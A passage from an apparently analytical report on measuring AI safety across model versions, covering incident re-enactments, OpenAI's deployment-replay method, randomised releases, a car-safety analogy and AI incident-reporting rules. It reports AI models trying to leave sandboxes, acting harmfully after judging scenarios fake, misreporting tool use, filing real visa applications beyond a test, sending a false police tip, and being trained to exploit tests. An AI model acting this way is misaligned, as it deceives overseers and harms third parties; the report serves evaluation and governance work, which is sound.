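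But the table doesn't show steady progress. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in the security exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. By Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did, although the company says Mythos 5 performed worse than every other production model across the re-enactments.

The percentages are also weak evidence of how often Claude behaves this way in real use. An automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often people give Claude impossible tasks of this kind.

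The models could often tell that the re-enactment was staged. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. That conclusion was correct in the re-enactment, though it had been a serious mistake in the original incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored better partly because they were less likely to conclude that they were in a simulation. A model that is better at spotting simulations could therefore score worse without being more dangerous in the real world.

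Some re-enactments don't reproduce the behaviour. When Anthropic staged a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models in the table carried it out. A variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tests carried out the attack in 38% of runs, which suggests that such training could be one cause. The eight models might still have carried out the attack in the real situation, which involved hundreds of cooperating agents.

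### Why replaying only failures is unfair

Anthropic also let nine models take over the original transcripts just before the harmful actions. In Mythos 5's transcript, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 declined to continue every time, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of reruns. The ranking was quite different in the internal research model's transcript, where Opus 5 almost never declined and the older Opus 4.6 declined in about 85% of reruns.

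In all three transcripts, the model that had caused the incident ranked at or near the bottom. We should expect this even if the models were equally safe overall, since the researchers chose each transcript because that model had failed in it.

Suppose two versions each give a dangerous answer to 100 of 10,000 prompts, but only 20 of those prompts are the same for both. Suppose also that each version always gives the same answer to a given prompt. A developer who replays version A's 100 failures on version B will see 20 dangerous answers and conclude that B is 80% safer. Replaying B's failures on A would make A look 80% safer. Only running both versions on all 10,000 prompts, or on a random sample of them, would show that they are equally dangerous.

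Incident reports are collections of failures, so testing a new model on complaints about the old one has the same bias. The test can show whether the company has fixed those failures, but it can't reveal new ones the update introduced.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

OpenAI has tried the fairer approach on a large scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a different version of the model write the next response. An automated grader then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about the use of tools. When two versions answer the same messages, differences in users, subjects or dates can't explain a gap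 between their results.

OpenAI also checked the method against what happened after each release. Williams and colleagues first looked at nine kinds of prohibited content over three upgrades, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. One of OpenAI's usual test sets, built from prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, was right in only 7 of the 13, about as often as guessing would be. One might expect this from tests made up of past failures.

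Replay did less well at predicting exact rates. For 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, its predictions for GPT-5.4 were closer than assuming no change from the previous version, but its average score was no better than that baseline's. Replay's advantage appears mainly when behaviour changes a lot.

The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4. It rose to 35.2, so a developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had mostly gone away when it had more than tripled.

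Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the actual product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. A developer comparing two versions should therefore generate new responses from both, instead of using logged responses for the old one. Any flaw in the replay system then affects both versions, though perhaps not equally.

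### What replay leaves out

Replay regenerates one response and stops, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to it. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early attempts to simulate several turns. This limitation matters because some harms develop over a whole conversation. For example, a distressed user talking to version A of a model might be in crisis by the tenth message. Version B might have calmed the user in the second message and prevented the crisis. Replaying the tenth message can't show this, because B would be responding to a crisis that A's replies helped create.

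Replay can also make a new version look safer than it is. In the earlier example, B asks more questions, which makes short conversations longer and riskier. Replaying A's logs would not show this, because they contain the mix of short and long conversations that people had with A. To learn how people respond to B, the developer has to let some people, preferably chosen at random, use it.

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files and websites that have changed since the original run. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' replies. When they gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services, another model could no longer distinguish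 real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without this material. They tested this on coding work by OpenAI's own employees, so the result may not hold for agents that book travel or send payments.

OpenAI says on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Replay reduces this problem because its prompts come from real users. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of those in every conventional test suite. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because someone could be watching, or worse, as in Anthropic's re-enactments, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

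Only developers have the logs. Even OpenAI's sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let the company use their data to improve its models. Outsiders can replay public collections such as WildChat, a set of conversations people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Using 100,000 of these conversations per model, Williams and colleagues predicted which of two versions would misbehave more. They were right in about 64% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

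The rule of three also limits how rare a harm replay can detect. With 100,000 conversations, OpenAI could expect to catch only behaviours that occur in at least about 0.003% of them. But with hundreds of millions of people using a chatbot every week, somebody will probably run into a rarer failure, and their report may be the developer's first sign of it. The developer can then write variations on the reported conversation and run them on every version.

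## What a common protocol adds, and what reporting rules require

A developer can add most of a protocol to a product that people already use. It is too late to plan how last year's data was collected, but some of the additions also help with old records.

| Addition | Gap it closes | Does it help with old records? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared case definition | Companies and databases count different things | Yes, if somebody kept the records |
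| Version and safeguard identifier on every record | One product name covers several systems | Only if the developer logged its changes |
| Exposure log | Counts have no denominator | Only if the usage totals survive |
| Random audit sample | Nobody knows the reporting probability | Only for sessions still on file |
| Random assignment of users to versions | Versions have different users, tasks and dates | No |

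### Definitions, identifiers and logs

A case definition has to specify what counts as one event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Depending on the definition, this counts as one incident, 20 incidents or a near miss.

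Such choices greatly change the totals. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that between July and October 2026, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents. By the executive's own tally of company reports and documented instances, the number is probably over 80.

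The definition should also require both the date the event happened and the date somebody noticed it. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. An analyst with only the discovery date would place the tip in late September, when the company may have been running a different version of the model.

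The identifier should change whenever the developer changes the model, system prompt, safety filter, router or tools. A developer that wants to keep its system prompt secret could use a random code for each combination. If the code appeared in every exported conversation, a user or journalist could include it in a report. Outsiders could then group reports about the same system without knowing what the code stood for.

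To measure exposure, the developer should count sessions, messages and agent actions under each code, separately for each type of task. It can keep these totals after it deletes the conversations, so old complaints can still be divided by usage from the same period. The developer should also set the size of the audit in advance and draw its sample from all sessions, because a sample of only flagged sessions would leave out anything the classifier missed.

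### How large a randomised release has to be

In a randomised release, the developer randomly assigns each user to version A or version B for the same period. On average, the two groups then have the same kinds of users and tasks, even in ways nobody recorded. The developer should assign people rather than sessions, because someone who moves between versions could carry a problem that began under A into a session with B. It should also compare people by the version they were assigned, even if some manage to switch, because those who switch aren't a random group.

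Suppose A causes harm in one session per 100,000 and B in half as many. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. If harms occur independently and the developer finds all of them, it needs roughly

**sessions per version = 7.85 × (A's rate + B's rate) ÷ (A's rate − B's rate)².**

The 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.000015 ÷ 0.000005², or about 4.7 million sessions per version. In that many sessions, the developer should find about 47 harms under A and 24 under B. Detecting rarer harms or smaller improvements would take far more sessions.

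| Harm under version A | Sessions per version to detect a halving | Sessions per version to detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 sessions | 47,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 sessions | 4.7 million | 35 million |
| 1 in 10 million sessions | 470 million | 3.5 billion |

A service with hundreds of millions of weekly users could probably collect 4.7 million sessions per version within a day. A company with 10,000 sessions a day on each version would need 470 days and would probably have replaced both versions by then. Many releases start with a small share of users. If only 1% of users get B, the developer knows A's rate almost exactly and needs about 2.6 million sessions on B.

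Real releases usually need a larger sample than the formula gives. If the developer detects only one harm in ten, the required size of each group rises from 4.7 million to 47 million. If each affected person has three harmful sessions instead of one, the harms are no longer independent and the number triples to about 14 million. If a fifth of the people assigned to B go back to A, the difference between the groups shrinks and each group needs about 7.8 million.

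Nobody can read 9.4 million transcripts, so the developer would need a classifier to find the harms. The classifier described earlier catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts. With it, the developer would need about 5.2 million sessions per version, and its staff would have to read about 5,200 false flags for each version, which is feasible. If the developer compared the total number of flags without reading them, it would need about 780 million sessions per version, because the false flags would obscure the difference.

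Random assignment doesn't guarantee that the classifier works equally well on both versions, so the developer has to test it on known cases written in each version's style. Complaints can't replace this test, because a friendlier version may get fewer complaints about equally bad advice.

### Cars that braking cannot protect

Competing companies have already pooled safety data on different products under one plan. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), formed in 2018, is a voluntary partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. MITRE, a non-profit, runs it as an independent third party. The partnership's 2025 study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, used equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles across 168 models. MITRE used vehicle identification numbers to match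 these records to 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states, and found that 7.7 million of the carmakers' vehicles had been in those crashes.

The researchers didn't have the mileage of 98 million vehicles, so they used a type of crash that automatic emergency braking should not affect. The system brakes when a car is about to hit the vehicle in front. It can't brake the car behind. The more people drive a car in traffic, the more often someone runs into the back of it, so the number of times that equipped cars were hit from behind can stand in for the distance they travelled. The calculation is

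**odds ratio = (equipped cars that hit the car in front ÷ equipped cars hit from behind) ÷ (the same ratio for unequipped cars).**

An odds ratio of 0.5 means that braking halved the number of crashes it was meant to prevent. The calculation is the same as for the reporting odds ratio, with rear impacts as the controls. Road-safety researchers call this method quasi-induced exposure.

PARTS could check this substitute against real distances, which analysts of incident reports usually can't do. In PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), the nine carmakers each supplied odometer readings for two models, a small SUV and a pickup. Some came from dealer visits and others from the vehicles' data connections.

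| | Equipped cars | Unequipped cars | Equipped ÷ unequipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion | 2.82 |
| Hit the car in front | 6,104 | 5,213 | 1.17 |
| Hit from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 | 2.47 |

Dividing 1.17 by 2.82 gives 58% fewer crashes per mile for equipped cars. The control method divides 1.17 by 2.47 instead, which gives 53%. After the researchers adjusted for model year, calendar year, state and fleet ownership, the reductions were 50% by mileage and 48% by the control method, and the 95% intervals overlapped.

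After adjustment, equipped cars were also hit from behind about 6% less often per mile. If the braking system caused that drop, the control method slightly understates the benefit. A true ratio of 0.50 would be measured as 0.50 ÷ 0.94 = 0.53, a 47% reduction instead of 50%. But careful drivers may have been more likely to buy equipped cars, and the mileage data included nothing about drivers. In a separate analysis by individual vehicle, the interval for this reduction included zero.

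The check is less informative about whether lane-keeping systems prevent cars from running off the road. The two methods gave similar reductions in these crashes, 13% by mileage and 15% by the control method, but the interval for the mileage figure ran from a 25% increase to a 40% reduction. PARTS also had usable mileage data for only about 44% of the crashed vehicles it wanted to study.

AI companies could copy this check. A few could confidentially give a third party the true session counts for two or three products. If reports of failed log-ins rose and fell with those counts, analysts would have some reason to use such reports in place of session counts for other products.

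### Results by model year

The main study found that automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same data to compare model years and injuries.

| Reduction in crashes into the car in front | Model years 2015–2017 | Model years 2021–2023 | All model years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 45.5% | 51.6% | 49.1% |
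| Moderate or worse injury | 49.1% | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 36.1% | 44.3% | 41.8% |

The improvement for all crashes is statistically significant. The results chapter reports no significant change in either injury row, but the discussion describes the change for moderate or worse injuries as significant. The figures for all crashes also differ slightly, at 44% and 53% in the summary and 46% and 52% in the main study.

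A larger uncertainty comes from how PARTS estimated the recent figures. By 2020 few new cars lacked automatic braking, so PARTS had few unequipped cars to compare with the equipped ones. Newer cars also tend to have fewer crashes for other reasons. PARTS therefore measured the yearly trend among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019, assumed that it continued in a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) and subtracted it. If that trend had sped up or levelled off, the estimate for 2021–2023 would be wrong. An AI company that moves every user to a new version also loses its comparison group, which it could avoid by leaving a small random group on the old version.

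The PARTS data showed whether a car left the factory with a feature, but not whether the driver had switched it on. This matters most for lane keeping, which drivers use less than the other features. The control crashes are also a poorer match for the crashes lane keeping is meant to prevent, because cars tend to run off rural roads with higher speed limits. The model was unstable when limited to fatal crashes.

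Pooling can hide differences between companies and between their systems. PARTS reports on a class of vehicle only if at least three carmakers have models in it, so that nobody can identify one company's results. The public learns that braking improved across the industry, but not which company's braking is worst. The pooled systems also use different sensors and settings, and the analysis couldn't distinguish between them.

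In the mileage study, estimates of the mileage at a date between two odometer readings were generally within 500 miles, less than 5% of a typical year's driving, even when the readings were two years apart. PARTS recommends running totals because a lost message doesn't corrupt them and because they are much less sensitive than records of individual trips. A developer could log exposure the same way by publishing a running total of sessions for each version code, probably monthly, since AI use grows much less evenly than driving.

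### One analysis plan, many databases

In the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel network, insurers and health systems keep their own patient data but convert them to a common format. A coordinating centre writes one analysis program, which specifies who counts as exposed to a drug, what counts as a case and which patients to compare. Each partner runs the program on its own computers and generally returns only summary results.

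AI developers could do the same with their logs. An outside body would send each company a program that counts sessions and confirmed cases by version code, type of task and month, and the companies would return the counts. If the analyst compares versions within each company before combining the results, differences between companies can't be mistaken for differences between versions. But a common format wouldn't make the logs equally complete. If one company's classifier missed half of its cases, the program's counts would omit them too.

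### What the rules collect

Few AI reporting rules call for this kind of data. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring companies to report AI incidents. In October, US federal agencies added a demand and some voluntary guidance.

| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | Usage figures? | Can outsiders analyse the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
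| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Not required | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | Not required | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Not required | No duty to publish |
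| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as California's | Not required | No duty to publish |
| White House demand, October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Not specified | Not specified |
| Federal practices, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents, voluntarily | Control incidents and near misses | Not requested | Public details "where appropriate" |

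Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on loans, have been delayed. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July moved those duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

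Article 72 comes closer to a protocol than anything else in these laws. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, and the EU's code of practice has a similar provision for general-purpose models. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies a method of analysis, so two companies could both comply fully while using incompatible case definitions and units of use.

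High reporting thresholds exclude many incidents that an analyst would want to study. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, notes that California officials placed the Hugging Face breach below the state's threshold, although OpenAI notified the EU. A law that covers only catastrophes will also produce very few reports. Detecting a halving of the incident rate takes about 70 cases across the two versions, so these reports are useful for investigating individual events but can't show that one version is safer than another.

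The White House demand could cover more. Hoefer reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is its term for AI) told developers in October to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later it put an official in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. Until that process defines an incident, each developer has to decide what to disclose.

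Three federal agencies published more detailed guidance on 16 October: NIST, which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so Anthropic's visa applications would probably qualify.

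The definition leaves out actions that result from an attacker's instructions, such as text hidden in a web page that an agent reads. Companies must judge the cause before they can count the event, and the cause is often unclear. It would be better to record every such event, with a field for whether an attacker was involved, so that analysts could count them with or without attacks.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies' guidance asks companies to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. A TechRadar contributor whose company sells security services objects that the guidance is written for the laboratories, not for the organisations their agents break into. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. The contributor recommends that potential victims keep their own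 access logs where agents can't alter them. These logs would also give analysts a source of cases that doesn't depend on what developers notice or choose to share.

NIST plans more guidance. It may extend its advice on keeping logs to cover AI telemetry and changes over a model's life, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants at a NIST workshop in May also discussed common formats for incident reports and detailed records of deployed models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Those steps could supply a shared case format and a version identifier, but usage totals and random audits would still be up to the companies.

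### Two sets of proposals

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules specifying the data that developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would check that they had fixed it and make sure other companies learned from the failure.

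These changes would mainly help investigators explain individual incidents. Rules on preserving data would also help with comparisons if they covered usage totals and version codes. Including near misses would provide many more cases, but incident totals from before and after the change could not be compared. Near-miss counts also depend heavily on how well a company monitors for them, so a regulator that collected them without an exposure log or an audit could end up punishing the most careful company.

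Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, respond to the RAISE Act, whose coverage depends partly on how much money and computing power went into training a model. They argue that a system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it are better guides to risk. For example, a model that was cheap to train but can make payments may be more dangerous than an expensive one that only answers questions.

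They also want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see what happens and so can't keep an exposure log or draw a random audit sample. Companies that host the model or build products on it could do both, but their records wouldn't cover private copies. Matias and Zhang call for standards for reporting and analyzing incidents, and for systems that make reporting cheaper. They warn that models trained by reinforcement learning have incentives to mislead testers and investigators, and that no method yet reliably prevents this.

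### Objections

The audits would be expensive. If a reader needs two minutes per session, auditing 100,000 sessions from each of two versions takes about 6,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people. A start-up can't afford that, though a large developer can. A regulator could scale the sample to the number of users, or require audits only for harms common enough to show up in them. The exposure log is much cheaper, because most developers already track usage for billing. Random assignment costs little where a company already releases versions gradually, although it leaves some people on the more dangerous version for longer. Setting a rule in advance for when to stop the comparison early would limit that harm.

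Privacy is a harder problem, since people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Companies can share counts without sharing transcripts, an approach like Sentinel's, and PARTS replaced vehicle identification numbers with masked codes before analysing the mileage. But an audit requires someone to read private conversations. Developers could remove names first and restrict the work to trained staff, or sample only users who had agreed to it, though those users may differ from the rest. Tables of counts can also expose people when a cell contains only one or two cases. The standard remedy is to hide small cells, but this would remove many of the rare harms the data are supposed to reveal.

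Companies may also object that usage figures and version changes are commercial secrets. PARTS shows that random codes and a trusted third party address much of this concern. But its three-company minimum gives limited protection, because if only three AI companies pooled their usage figures, each could subtract its own from the total and learn its two rivals' combined usage. A regulator could hold each company's figures in confidence and publish only the comparisons between versions, which reveal less about a company's size.

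The strongest objection to reporting rules is that they may discourage companies from looking for harm. McGregor argues that a candid record of harms is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find. He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability, and governments to start with security incidents, where sharing is less contentious. His advice to companies may well make products safer, but it would leave outsiders with less to analyse. GovAI suggests pilot schemes that give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. McGregor also points to aviation, where people report failures because they know the aim is to prevent the next one.

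A common protocol would remove one reason companies have for not searching their transcripts for incidents. At present, a company that searches thoroughly finds more incidents and gets worse headlines than one that doesn't search. If every company had to audit the same share of its sessions by the same rules, searching thoroughly would no longer make a company look worse than the others. The audits would also create records that courts could demand, so legal protection would have to cover them as well. It shouldn't protect a company from liability for the harm itself, or people who were hurt would lose compensation for the sake of better data.
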